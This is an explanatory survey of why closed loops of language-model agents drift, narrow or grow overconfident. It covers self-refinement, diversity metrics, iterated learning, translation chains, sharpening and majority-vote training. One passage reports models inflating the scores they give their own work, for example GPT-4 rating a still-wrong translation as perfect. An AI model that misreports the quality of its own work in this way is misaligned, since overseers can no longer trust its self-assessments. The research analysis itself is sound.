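# Why closed loops of language-model agents tend to degrade

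## How a closed loop of language-model agents works and what counts as getting worse

A large language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. An agent is such a model inside a larger program that gives it a task, acts on what it writes and calls it again. Developers now often have agents work on their own output. One call writes a draft, another criticises it, a third rewrites it, and the cycle repeats with the new draft. The system is a closed loop if language models perform every step and nothing independent of them checks whether the draft is correct.

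Interest in such systems has grown very fast. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) gathered 1,250 papers on AI systems that take part in their own improvement, and 74% of those papers dated from 2026. The hope is that a model can improve its work without human involvement, but it may make the work worse instead. "Worse" can mean several things, and a loop can get worse in one sense while getting better in another, so this section first explains how the loop works.

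### Likelihood, sampling and temperature

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For a prompt x and an answer y that consists of the tokens y1, y2, y3 and so on, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

p(y | x) = p(y1 | x) × p(y2 | x, y1) × p(y3 | x, y1, y2) × …

This product is the answer's likelihood. To produce text, the program draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. This process is called sampling, and its randomness is why the same prompt can yield different answers on different runs. The many answers with low probability make up the tail. Most of these are rubbish, but some are correct.

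Temperature is a setting that controls how random the sampling is. The model gives each token a raw score, and the program divides the scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities. Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024) explain in *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* that a temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, that at a temperature near 0 the program always picks the top token, and that a very high temperature makes all tokens equally probable. If three tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to roughly 78%, 20% and 2%, and a temperature of 2 changes them to roughly 47%, 33% and 19%. In both cases, the chance of sampling the rarest token changes but the ranking of the tokens stays the same.

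A model's most likely answer can be worse than a less likely one, because the model learns to predict text and text repeats popular mistakes. An answer's probability is also split among its possible phrasings. If a model spreads 50% of its probability evenly over ten phrasings of the right answer and puts 20% on a single phrasing of a wrong one, sampling gives the right answer half the time. The most likely single string is still wrong, because each correct phrasing has only a 5% probability.

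The most probable long text can also be very unlike a typical one. Welleck and colleagues illustrate this with a slightly biased coin. If heads has a probability of 0.51, the most probable result of 100 flips is 100 heads in a row, which almost nobody will ever see. Similarly, an exact search for the most probable machine translation often returns an empty sentence. In *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, Eikema and Aziz (2020) attribute this to even the top translation having so little probability that its rank is close to arbitrary.

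Likelihood can still be useful across a set of different questions, where answers with higher probability are often more likely to be right. But *When are likely answers right?* (Zenn and Geiping, 2026) found no consistent link between probability and correctness among different answers to the same question, which is the comparison a loop makes when it picks between drafts.

### One turn of the loop

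The standard recipe comes from *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023). It needs one model, three prompts and no training, so the model's weights (the numbers that training sets) stay fixed. One of the paper's example tasks is to write a function that adds up the numbers from 1 to N.

1. **Draft.** The model receives the task and writes a function that runs through the numbers one by one.
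2. **Critique.** The same model receives the task and the draft, with a request for feedback. It replies that the code is slow and that the formula N(N+1)/2 would do the job.
3. **Revision.** The same model receives the task, the draft and the feedback, and writes a shorter function that uses the formula.
4. **Acceptance.** Some rule settles whether the revision replaces the draft and whether the loop stops.
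5. **Return.** The draft, the feedback and the revision go into the prompt for the next turn.

The rule for accepting a revision varies widely between loops. Madaan and colleagues keep the last revision, and stop after a set number of turns (at most four in their set-up) or when the feedback contains a signal to stop. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, describe a stricter version in which the model scores each revision and keeps it only if it scores higher than the old draft. This guarantees only that the model's own score never falls. If the model overrates a bad revision, that revision stays and the next turn builds on it.

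The return step puts the model's earlier text into its next prompt. The weights don't change, but every probability the model computes depends on the prompt, so a mistake in the first draft can affect the second. Designers choose how much of the history to return. Madaan and colleagues append all earlier drafts and feedback so that the model can avoid repeating its errors, while Xu and colleagues pass on only the latest round.

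Welleck and colleagues divide all such designs into three parts: a generator that writes the first draft, a source of extra information, and a refiner that rewrites the draft using that information. Nearly all the dispute about closed loops is about the source of extra information.

### One model, several copies, or a separate judge

In self-refinement, a single model plays every role and only the prompt changes, so the model that missed an error while drafting then has to find it.

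A second design puts several copies of a model, or several different models, in conversation. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (Kong, Lai and colleagues, 2026) uses a deliberately bare version, in which three agents speak in random order, round after round, with no task or reward. Each agent sees its instructions, an assigned identity, the recent conversation and older exchanges retrieved from its memory. Another model sorts the messages and routes them to recipients. There is no step that accepts or rejects messages, so whatever an agent says can become input for the others. Other discussion systems have a task and end with a vote or a final summary.

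Engineers who build products tend to prefer a pipeline with a separate evaluator. In March 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, described one for building web applications. A planner turns a request of one to four sentences into a full specification, a generator writes the code, and an evaluator grades it. The generator and the evaluator agree on what counts as done before each stretch of work. Each grading criterion has a threshold, and work that falls below any of them goes back to the generator with detailed comments. The evaluator is separate because agents tend to praise their own work. It is still a language model and is also lenient toward what language models write, but Anthropic's engineer found it far easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make a generator critical of itself.

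### What the loop keeps and what it lets in

In the loops above, the improvement disappears when the conversation ends. Other loops keep their output. An agent may save its notes, summaries or working procedures in a library and load them into later tasks, with the weights still fixed. Or developers may train the model on its own text, which changes the weights and so affects every later answer. Chen and colleagues stress that errors are much more serious when output is kept, because a corrupted entry in a shared library spreads, whereas a bad revision is lost when the conversation ends. Training on a model's own output can also lead to model collapse, in which models get worse over successive generations of such training.

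The other big difference is whether the loop receives information from outside. A grounded loop has the same steps as a closed one but also receives an independent signal of correctness, which can be a test result, a proof checker's verdict, a measurement or a human judgement. A compiler, for example, can report where a program is broken and what sort of error it has. Welleck and colleagues similarly distinguish extrinsic refinement, which receives information from outside the generator, from intrinsic refinement, which doesn't.

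Papers use these terms somewhat differently. Chen and colleagues call a loop closed when no human reviews its changes, so they would count a system checked only by a proof checker as closed. For the question of whether errors can survive, that loop is grounded, because a proof checker rejects a false proof however plausible it looks. Welleck and colleagues treat feedback from a second model as outside information. That feedback may well be new to the first model, but it is not an independent signal of correctness, so a loop that has no other feedback is still closed.

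Many real systems are only partly closed. Anthropic's evaluator opens the finished application in a browser and clicks through it, so it can observe directly that a button does nothing. Whether the page looks good is still one model's judgment of another's work. Tests that a model writes for its own code are similar, because the computer runs them but the model chooses what they check.

### Three kinds of decline and how to measure them

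A loop can decline by converging on high-likelihood answers, as its drafts move turn by turn toward what the model would readily have written anyway. Convergence does harm when the likely answer is wrong, or when the task has many good answers and the goal is to explore them. If the likely answer is right, as it may be for a sum, convergence improves the output.

A loop can also get worse by losing rare but correct content, either because it discards rare drafts that are right or because it stops producing them. The third kind of decline is a rise in the system's confidence without a rise in its accuracy. The three can occur together or separately, and no single metric measures all three.

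**Accuracy** is the share of questions on which the final answer is right. Measuring it requires an answer key, which an essay or a research idea doesn't have. It can also hide a large loss. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) gives the example of two systems that both score 50%. The first has an even chance of solving each question, while the second always solves half the questions and never solves the rest. If each system tries every question ten times, the first will solve about 99.9% of the questions at least once, and the second still only 50%. A loop that turned the first system into the second would leave accuracy unchanged, but the system could no longer solve half the questions.

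**Coverage** picks up that loss. It is the share of questions that at least one attempt, or at least one agent, gets right. Researchers usually call it pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. If a model has written n answers to a question and c of them are correct, the chance that a random k of them include a correct one is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) counts the ways to choose k items from n. With one correct draft in ten and five picks, the chance is one half. Averaging over questions gives the coverage of the whole set. Accuracy and coverage can move in opposite directions, which is why *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends plotting the whole curve from one attempt to hundreds. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) makes the related point that an agent system can raise its average accuracy by solving the same tasks over and over without solving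 any new ones.

Coverage, the share of problems for which some candidate is correct, limits what a loop can achieve by selection. *Breaking Diffusion* (2026) notes that no rule for selecting among candidates can do better than this share. Once a loop no longer has a correct draft, a better judge can't pick one until the generator writes it again.

But coverage can also overstate a system's ability. It counts a question as solved if one of a hundred answers is right, even if nobody could tell which one. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) treats identifying the right answer as a separate and equally important problem. With enough attempts, coverage also counts lucky guesses. And it ignores variety among the correct answers, as *LUMOS* (2026) points out, so a loop that stops producing nine of ten valid proofs can keep a perfect score. Average accuracy alone isn't enough to calculate coverage. Treating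 ten attempts at 50% accuracy as independent coin flips predicts 99.9% coverage, which is far too high for the rigid system. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) calls this shortfall a "correlation tax".

**Embedding distance** measures convergence more directly. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and texts with similar meanings should have similar embeddings. The distance between two embeddings is usually one minus the cosine of the angle between them. Kong and colleagues measure this distance between the current stretch of a conversation and its opening, between neighbouring stretches, and between separate conversations at the same point. They also count distinct words, mainly to show why a word count isn't enough, since agents can keep using new words for the same few ideas.

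Distance between texts is also an incomplete measure of degradation. A conversation can move far from its opening before the agents start repeating the same message indefinitely. Two runs can be far apart even when both produce gibberish. A right answer can also be very close to a wrong one if they differ only by a digit or a "not".

**The Vendi score** measures the variety within a collection instead of how far it has travelled. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, start from a table K of similarities between every pair of n items, where 1 means identical and 0 means nothing in common. They divide the table by n, take its eigenvalues λ (numbers that show how the variation splits into separate directions) and compute

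Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ log λ)

The result is an effective number of distinct items. Four identical drafts score 1, four completely different drafts score 4, and two pairs of duplicates score 2. Kong and colleagues divide the score by the number of items so they can compare collections of different sizes.

The user decides what counts as similar, and the Vendi score doesn't measure quality, so Friedman and Dieng advise pairing it with a measure that does. The more serious weakness for closed loops is that the score changes little when rare answers disappear. For 99 copies of one answer and a single copy of a completely different one, the score is about 1.06. If the different answer is lost, the score falls to 1, a change easy to mistake for noise, even though that answer may have been the only correct one. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) offers variants that give rare items more weight.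 With the variant of order 0.1, the same hundred answers score about 1.72.

The test for the third kind of decline compares a system's stated confidence with its accuracy. Answers given with 90% confidence should be right about 90% of the time. Suppose accuracy stays at 60% over ten turns while average stated confidence climbs from 65% to 90%. The excess confidence has grown from 5 points to 30, but measuring accuracy alone would show no change. Averages can mislead here too. A system that gives every answer 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time looks perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help distinguish good answers from bad ones.

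When the model gives scores instead of percentages, Xu and colleagues measure self-bias, the average of the model's score for its own work minus the work's true quality. In one of their examples, GPT-4 translated a Yoruba sentence about four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic and no longer are, but its draft described four rats that had developed diabetes. On a scale from −25 (worst) to 0 (perfect), a human and the model both scored the draft −11, so the self-bias was 0. After two revisions, the translation still described rats with diabetes and the human score was still −11, but the model scored it 0, so the self-bias was 11.

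Since overrating and underrating can cancel out in an average, Xu and colleagues also measure how lopsided the errors are. They would ideally use human ratings to measure true quality, but for most translations they use an automatic metric that compares the output with a reference translation. Self-bias can grow even while the work improves, if the model's scores for its own work rise faster than the quality does.

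### Four views of the loop

There are four competing explanations of what happens when such a loop runs. The first is that the loop narrows because it receives no new information, and reprocessing the same material can't make up for that. The second is that the judge causes the decline by rewarding answers to which the model already assigns high probability. The third is that agents stop being independent once they read one another's output, so their agreement is no longer good evidence. The fourth, opposing view is that a loop can improve without outside help on tasks where checking an answer is easier than producing one. Experiments can address the main disagreements by testing whether a single model narrows when it has no partners to copy, whether a better judge helps if it brings no new facts, whether agents preserve more correct answers when they work apart, and on which tasks a model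 can recognise a good answer that it would seldom write.

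## The view that a closed loop narrows because nothing new enters it

A closed loop can rework the information already in a model, but it can't add to it. People who think closed loops inherently degrade start from this limit, which a theorem called the data processing inequality states precisely.

### The data processing inequality

The theorem concerns mutual information, written I(X;Y), which measures in bits how much uncertainty about X disappears when one learns Y. It is zero if the two are unrelated. Suppose someone computes Z from Y alone, perhaps with some random choices thrown in, so that X can affect Z only through Y. Then

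I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

For example, suppose someone tosses a fair coin in another room and a witness notes the result correctly 90% of the time. The note carries about 0.53 bits of information about the toss, out of a possible 1. A copyist who never saw the coin then copies the note, also with 90% accuracy. The copy matches the coin 82% of the time and carries 0.32 bits, and a copy of the copy carries 0.20. A perfect copyist would keep all 0.53 bits, but no copyist, however intelligent, could add to them from the note alone.

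In a closed loop, X stands for the facts. They shaped the model through its training data, and some of them may be in the prompt. The model then writes a draft, reads it and writes a revision. Both texts come from the model and the prompt alone, so

I(facts; revision) ≤ I(facts; model and prompt)

If neither the training data nor the prompt contains a company's sales for last month, even a hundred revisions can't supply them. The loop may produce a figure, but it would be right only by luck.

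A revision can contain more information than the draft before it, because the model still has its weights, as well as the draft, when it revises. In the second round it may recall something that it left out of the first. So the limit on self-refinement is what the model and the prompt contain, which can be much more than the first draft does.

The step-by-step version does hold when the model can get the information only from the text. For example, a model might repeatedly translate a news story about an event it has never read about elsewhere. Once a detail drops out of the text, the model can restore it only by guessing.

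### Zenil's argument from closure

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, build a broader argument on the same idea. They are arguing against the hope that a model could train its successors on its own output and so improve without limit. Their first point is that imitation has no direction. If a successor R trains on text from a model Q, the average loss that training tries to reduce is

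H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

H(Q), the entropy of Q, measures how spread out Q's output is, and the successor can't change it. D(Q‖R) measures how much R differs from Q and is zero only when they are identical, so the best possible successor is an exact copy of Q.

Real training uses a finite sample, so the copy is never exact, but the differences are noise. Zenil and colleagues work out a simple case in which each generation adopts the frequencies in N samples from the previous one. Diversity, the chance that two random outputs differ, then falls on average by 1/N of its current value each generation, which is one route to model collapse.

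So improvement needs a way to tell a better model from one that is merely different. Zenil and colleagues call a loop epistemically closed to the extent that its training targets, evidence and evaluators all come from the same family of models, with no independent signal of correctness. In such a loop, a rising score may mean only that the parts agree more. A model that has the wrong date for a treaty will write that date in its draft, approve it as judge and keep it when revising, because each step relies on the same mistake.

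On this definition, it doesn't matter whether humans take part or how much of the data is synthetic. A program that learns chess or Go by playing against itself generates all its own games, but Zenil and colleagues don't count it as closed. The rules and the winning condition lie outside the program, so a bad strategy loses however highly the program rates it. They also don't count a model whose proofs go to a sound proof checker, or one that rewrites code and measures how fast it runs. All of these are grounded loops. The harder case is open-ended improvement, in which the evaluator has to get better too and no fixed rule defines success.

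The paper also withdraws an earlier, stronger claim that outside data must always make up at least some fixed share of each update. Zenil and colleagues now accept that the share can shrink toward zero if the corrections add up to enough over time. Very little outside data may be enough. In simulations of simple statistical models, *Lost in Retraining* (2025) found cases where a single outside data point prevented collapse.

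*Entropy-Reservoir Bregman Projection* (2025) makes the stronger claim that an inflow of entropy from outside is necessary and almost sufficient for long-term stability, and it presents this as a universal law of closed loops. But entropy measures only variety. A random number generator supplies plenty of entropy but no evidence about what is true, so a loop could be stable in this sense and still be wrong.

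### Where a chain of learners ends up

The data processing inequality doesn't predict where a loop will go once it has lost its starting material. Defenders of the closure view use iterated learning to predict that, a model from research on how languages evolve. In the model, each learner hears some utterances, infers which language produced them, and then produces utterances for the next learner.

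Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, analysed such chains mathematically. Their learners all start with the same prior, the probability they give each language before hearing anything. They update it by Bayes' rule, multiplying the prior for each language by the probability of the data under that language, then rescaling the results to add up to 1.

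Their simplest example has two languages, A and B, with a single word that speakers use for some objects and not for others. The languages agree on half the objects. Speakers make mistakes 5% of the time, each learner hears about one object, and the prior for A is 60%. There are three possible cases:

| What the learner hears | Chance if the speaker uses A | Chance if the speaker uses B | Learner's probability for A afterwards |
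|---|---|---|---|
| Fits both languages equally | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| Favours A | 47.5% | 2.5% | 96.6% |
| Favours B | 2.5% | 47.5% | 7.3% |

Suppose first that learners sample, so that someone who gives A a probability of 60% adopts it 60% of the time. A learner taught by an A speaker then adopts A with probability

0.5 × 0.6 + 0.475 × 0.966 + 0.025 × 0.073 ≈ 0.76

and a learner taught by a B speaker adopts A with probability

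0.5 × 0.6 + 0.025 × 0.966 + 0.475 × 0.073 ≈ 0.36

If the first speaker uses B, the chance that each successive learner uses A is 36%, 50%, 56%, 58% and 59%. If the first speaker uses A, the chances are 76%, 66%, 63%, 61% and 60%. Both chains settle at 60%, the prior probability of A, because the prior influences the chain in every generation and the first speaker's language influences it only once.

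Now suppose that each learner adopts whichever language is more probable. When the evidence fits both languages, every learner now picks A, because 60% is more than half. The student of a B speaker switches to A 52.5% of the time, while the student of an A speaker switches to B only 2.5% of the time. The chain settles where the two flows balance, with A's share at

0.525 / (0.525 + 0.025) ≈ 95%

A 60% preference has become 95% usage. Any prior between 50% and 95% would give the same result, since a slight preference is enough to decide every ambiguous case. *Simplicity and Specificity in Language* likewise concludes that in human languages a weak learning bias can produce a pattern with almost no exceptions. But the exaggeration depends on ambiguous evidence. If the two languages disagreed about every object, the learners who choose the more probable language would split evenly, and the 60%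 preference would have no effect.

The starting point eventually stops mattering in both chains, but only the second chain narrows. Among learners who sample, language B remains at 40% indefinitely. A lack of new information is therefore enough to explain why the starting point stops mattering, but explaining the loss of minority options also requires assuming that something in the chain favours the most probable option.

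The forgetting can be quick. *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (2016) cites a model with n equally probable languages in which learning stops after a number of rounds that grows only slightly faster than the logarithm of n. Forgetting was also quick in a human experiment described in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026), where participants learned a relation between two quantities from the previous person's answers. Within one to four generations, the answers converged on a rising straight line, whatever data the first person in each chain had seen.

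### From Bayesian learners to language models

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, apply this theory to language models. The model's training and instructions supply the prior, the text from the previous round is the data, and reading that text in the prompt corresponds to learning. Self-refinement fits the theory in that the same model starts every round with the same prior. It fits less well in that the theory assumes learners pass on only examples, whereas self-refinement also passes on criticism.

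The main result is that when agents choose the most probable hypothesis, after enough rounds all the probability ends up on a single hypothesis at a peak of the prior. Griffiths and Kalish found a weaker effect for learners of this kind, because noise kept language B present in about 5% of cases. Complete collapse is therefore probably an idealisation.

Ren and colleagues see the amplification as sometimes useful. If a good hypothesis starts slightly ahead of a bad one, the loop can turn that narrow lead into near certainty, which is what a designer would want. But if there are two good hypotheses, the loop will lose the second even if its prior is only slightly lower. To keep both, they suggest stopping the loop early or adding examples from the second hypothesis. When the prior favours a bad hypothesis, they propose an "interaction phase", in which a task or some feedback rules out unsuitable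 hypotheses before anything passes to the next round. The loop then converges on a peak among the remaining hypotheses.

According to *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, something similar happens in human chains. People who only learned an artificial language and passed it on ended up with a degenerate one, while people who also had to communicate with it developed structured languages. They had to make themselves understood, and following their own preferences wasn't enough to do that. Ren and colleagues allow the feedback to come from another language model, but that feedback may reflect the same prior it is meant to correct.

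To test the theory, they showed a model which combinations of objects turned on a light and asked it for the underlying rule. The model then generated new examples from its rule, and those examples became the input for the next round. They report that experiments with several models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Haiku, support their predictions.

It is less certain how closely language models resemble these idealised learners. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) uses such chains to measure models' assumptions about the world, but warns that neural networks are far from ideal Bayesian learners. The method works only if the models sample their answers, so *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) examines whether they sample or choose deterministically, which is the difference between the 60% and the 95% in the example above.

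### Repeated translation and rephrasing

The most direct experiments resemble the children's game of telephone. A model translates or rephrases a text, its output becomes the next input, and the original is not used again. With no judge in the loop, any changes come from the rewriting and from how the program picks words.

Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, translated English documents into another language and back 100 times. One text began with a lorry driver who was fined after slabs fell from his lorry and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. After Llama 3.1 8B had translated the text into Thai and back ten times, it was a bus that received a $50,000 fine, because of a falling rock. After 100 round trips, a small car received $50,000 in compensation for a collision with a rock, and there was also an explosion.

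Mohamed and colleagues measured the damage by having another model split each text into statements and check them against the original. When the translation chain ran through French, Thai, Chinese and German, only about 5% of the statements still agreed with the original after ten rounds, and about 4% after 100. Chains that used only French lost facts far more slowly.

The loss wasn't inevitable, though. With the temperature close to zero and French as the other language, accuracy dipped slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady. Stricter instructions not to add, omit or change anything also helped. This is consistent with the data processing inequality, under which processing can't add information about the original but doesn't have to lose any. The experiment used models of seven to nine billion parameters, small even for 2025, so the speed of the decline is weak evidence of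 how quickly today's best systems would degrade.

Texts can also narrow without losing their meaning. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had models paraphrase sentences 15 times in a row. The models soon alternated between two phrasings rather than finding new ones. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, each version scored 0.83 against the one from two rounds earlier for GPT-4o-mini and 0.60 for Llama 3 70B, whereas an ordinary paraphrase scores about 0.32 against its source. Each new version also became easier for the model to predict, and the alternatives it generated became less diverse, as measured by the Vendi score.

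The cycle persisted when Wang and colleagues switched at random between four prompts or alternated between four models. Text from the other models became easier for Llama 3 8B to predict, which suggests that different models tend toward similar wording.

But this set-up involved selection, because at each round the program drew ten paraphrases and passed on the most probable one, much like the learners who turned a 60% preference into 95% usage. Passing on one of the ten at random weakened the cycle with little loss of meaning. The models with the strongest cycles also tended to preserve meaning best, so convergence here was separate from loss of content.

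Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, studied chains without that selection step and compared two ways of choosing tokens. The first, greedy decoding, always takes the most probable token. These chains typically soon settled on one unchanging sentence or a short cycle of sentences. For example, given "We begin with a prologue", Qwen2.5-7B kept alternating between "begin" and "start".

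The second way was ordinary sampling, using GPT-4o-mini at a temperature of 0.7. A chain produced an average of 24 to 31 different sentences in 50 rounds, depending on the source of the text, and 104 to 163 in 500 rounds. Between rounds 451 and 500, roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the chains still produced at least one sentence they had not produced before. Only 5% to 11% had narrowed to three sentences or fewer. So a chain may reach an equilibrium, cycle or keep producing new sentences, and Geng and colleagues found that the outcome depended more on the decoding method than on the prompt.

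These counts probably overstate the variety, because a sentence counts as new even if only one word differs, and each chain kept returning to a core of about ten sentences. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that every closed loop must narrow.

Mathematically, a closed loop need not narrow. A chain that starts from one fixed sentence has no variety, so random rewriting can only add some at first. But if two chains start from different sentences and the model rewrites both in the same way, their outputs can never become easier to tell apart, which is another form of the data processing inequality. Each chain can produce a wider range of sentences while retaining less evidence of where it began.

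How strongly the model's own tendencies take over depends on how much freedom the task gives it. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) ran six models through chains of 50 steps, with instructions to rephrase a text, take inspiration from it or continue it. They measured how far the toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length of the last text depended on those of the first. A weaker dependence meant a stronger attractor, their term for the state toward which the texts drift.

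The pull was strongest when models continued the text and weakest when they rephrased it. The direction also varied, with some models making the texts shorter and others making them longer. The positivity scores for two Llama models split into two groups, so even a strong attractor needn't be a single point. The agents in Kong and colleagues' long conversations had even more freedom because they had no task.

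Perez and colleagues use the term "attractors" instead of "priors" because they doubt that language models have priors in the sense that people do. Their results support the view that a model's tendencies replace the original content, but do not show whether Bayes' rule describes this process.

### What a loop can work out without new information

The weakness of the closure view is that much useful work requires no new information. The clues in a sudoku determine its solution, so the completed grid contains no information, in the technical sense, that the clues didn't, but it is still quite useful to someone who couldn't solve the puzzle.

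Zenil and colleagues accept this point and give a small example. Suppose a list has eight places, one of which holds a 1 and the rest 0. The list determines the position of the 1, which is 3 bits of information. A program that has read half the list has gained 2 bits on average, and one that has read all of it has gained 3. The program extracts more information by doing more computation, even though the list stays the same. Similarly, a large number determines its factors, but finding them takes computation.

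A closed loop can therefore improve a proof, a calculation or a plan by deriving consequences from what it already has. It may still fail, for example by finding the right step and then rejecting it, but that would be a failure of judgement rather than a shortage of information.

The data processing inequality best explains the permanent loss of facts that only the text contained, as in the translation chains. It explains why the lorry driver never came back, but not why he disappeared so quickly. Many practical loops avoid this problem by keeping the original task in the prompt, and Madaan and colleagues' version of self-refinement also keeps every earlier draft. A model with fixed weights can also produce a rare answer again after dropping it, if it could produce that answer in the first place.

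The inequality also gives a reason to distrust some increases in confidence. If the agents in a loop become more confident about last month's sales figure without new evidence, the extra confidence is unjustified. Extra confidence in a sudoku solution might be justified, because the agents may have worked out more of the grid. The inequality doesn't explain why confidence rises in either case.

This view explains convergence on high-likelihood answers least well. Chains of learners that sample keep their minority options, and most of the rephrasing chains that used sampling were still producing new sentences after 450 rounds. The clear narrowing came when learners chose the most probable language, or when a program always took the top token or passed on the most probable of ten paraphrases. A closed loop leaves this preference for probable outputs uncorrected, but the preference has to come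 from how the loop chooses.

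## The view that the judge rewards whatever the model already finds likely

Most closed loops use a judge to choose between drafts, and in the second explanation of decline, the judge is at fault. A judge that shares the generator's weights, or was trained on much the same text, will tend to favour what the generator would have written anyway. The loop then keeps likely drafts and discards unlikely ones, including correct ones.

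Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer to a question 40% of the time, the right answer 35% of the time, and other answers the remaining 25%. A loop collects eight independent drafts and a judge picks one. At least one draft contains the right answer 96.8% of the time, so a judge that always recognises the right answer will pick it that often. A judge that picks the answer the model finds most likely will return the common wrong answer whenever a draft contains it, which happens 98.3% of the time. It picks the right answer only 1.7% of the time from the same drafts.

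Real judges fall somewhere between these extremes. Chen and colleagues call a loop near the bad extreme self-confirming, and say this happens because a generator and a judge with the same weights make correlated mistakes. They cite research on training in which rewards tied to a model's confidence disproportionately favored its most confident mistakes.

### Sharpening

The theory behind this view comes from *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024). Several experiments had improved models by training them on their own output, even though the data processing inequality implies that this cannot add new information. The paper's explanation is that a model can contain knowledge that is hard to extract. A model can quickly compute the likelihood of any given text, but no known method can quickly find the likeliest of all possible texts in the worst case. So a model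 may assign a good answer a higher likelihood than any other and still hardly ever write it.

Huang and colleagues define sharpening as any process that shifts a model toward responses with a higher "self-reward", a score that comes from the model alone. The score could be a verdict from the model acting as judge, or some measure of its confidence. For their theory they use the simplest option, the log-probability of the response:

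r(y | x) = log p(y | x)

A fully sharpened model always gives the response with the highest score. To sharpen a model partway, developers can train it to maximise its average score minus a penalty, β × D(new‖old), where D measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones. The best solution multiplies each response's old probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. With log-probability as the score, this comes to

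new p(y | x) ∝ p(y | x)^(1 + 1/β)

If β is 1, each probability is squared before rescaling. Two responses with probabilities of 4% and 2% start at a ratio of 2 to 1 and end at 4 to 1. As β approaches zero, only the most likely response remains. Lowering the temperature has a similar effect, but it acts on one token at a time rather than on whole responses, as sharpening does.

Sharpening makes some of what the model already has easier to reach, but it helps only if the highest-scoring responses are also good. To check this, Huang and colleagues drew 50 responses to each question from seven models on six tasks, kept the one with the highest likelihood and compared it with greedy decoding. The selected responses were often more accurate. On a set of competition maths problems, correct responses from the small model Phi-3.5-Mini also had noticeably higher likelihood than incorrect ones.

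This seems to conflict with Zenn and Geiping's finding that likelihood has no consistent link to correctness among answers to the same question. Pooling all the problems may explain part of the difference, because it mixes easy problems, where answers are both likely and right, with hard ones. But pooling can't explain why choosing by likelihood among 50 responses to a single question helped. On those tasks, likelihood must have been related to the quality of the response. Likelihood is probably a useful guide on some tasks and a poor one on others, so a designer who relies on it needs to know which kind of task the loop is used for.

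### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out what happens when developers repeat such a step. RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which strengthens the responses that a checker marks as correct. The unsupervised version has no answer key. In the variant that He and colleagues analyse in most detail, the model answers a question many times and its most common answer stands in for the correct one. Every response with that answer earns a reward of 1, and every other response earns 0. (They call this the majority answer, though it needs only to be the most common one.)

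Let p be the total probability of the majority answer before an update. The best update again multiplies each response's probability by exp(r/β). That factor is e^(1/β) for responses with the majority answer and 1 for all others, so before rescaling the probabilities add up to p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p. Dividing by this total gives the new probability of the majority answer:

p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

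The probability of everything else is (1 − p) divided by the same total. Dividing one by the other gives a simpler form:

p′ / (1 − p′) = e^(1/β) × p / (1 − p)

The odds of the majority answer therefore grow by the same factor in every round. With β = 1 the factor is about 2.72. For the question above, where a wrong answer leads by 40% to 35%, the rounds go as follows:

| Round | Leading wrong answer | Right answer | All other answers |
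|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40.0% | 35.0% | 25.0% |
| 1 | 64.4% | 20.7% | 14.8% |
| 2 | 83.1% | 9.8% | 7.0% |
| 3 | 93.1% | 4.1% | 2.9% |
| 4 | 97.3% | 1.6% | 1.1% |

The right answer becomes less likely only because it started as the model's second most likely answer. At the start, ten attempts would include it at least once 98.7% of the time, but after four rounds they would do so about 15% of the time. Over those rounds, the model's agreement with itself rises from 40% to 97%, so anyone who treats agreement as a sign of correctness will trust the model more as it becomes almost always wrong.

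If we swap the two answers, so that the right one starts at 40% and the wrong one at 35%, the same arithmetic makes the model right 97% of the time after four rounds. Accuracy ends up near 100% or near zero, depending on which answer starts five percentage points ahead.

A real set of questions will contain both kinds. If the right answer leads on 60% of them and a wrong one leads on the other 40%, with the same starting numbers, average accuracy rises from 38% to 59% over four rounds. But on the 40% where a wrong answer leads, the model almost never gives the right answer anymore, though it used to about a third of the time. A developer who watched only the average would miss this and call the training a success.

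The wording of responses can stay varied because the reward depends only on the final answer, so different ways of reaching the same answer keep their relative probabilities. He et al. prove that the process ends with the model's original mix of responses, restricted to those that give the majority answer. A measure of distance between texts might still show plenty of diversity, even though only one answer is left.

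### What the calculation assumes

The table assumes that every update reaches its optimum. In practice, training takes a small step toward the optimum and then collects new responses, so the new probability falls between p and p′. This slows the process but doesn't change its direction. He et al. show that the majority answer still approaches 100%, as long as each step makes at least a minimum amount of progress.

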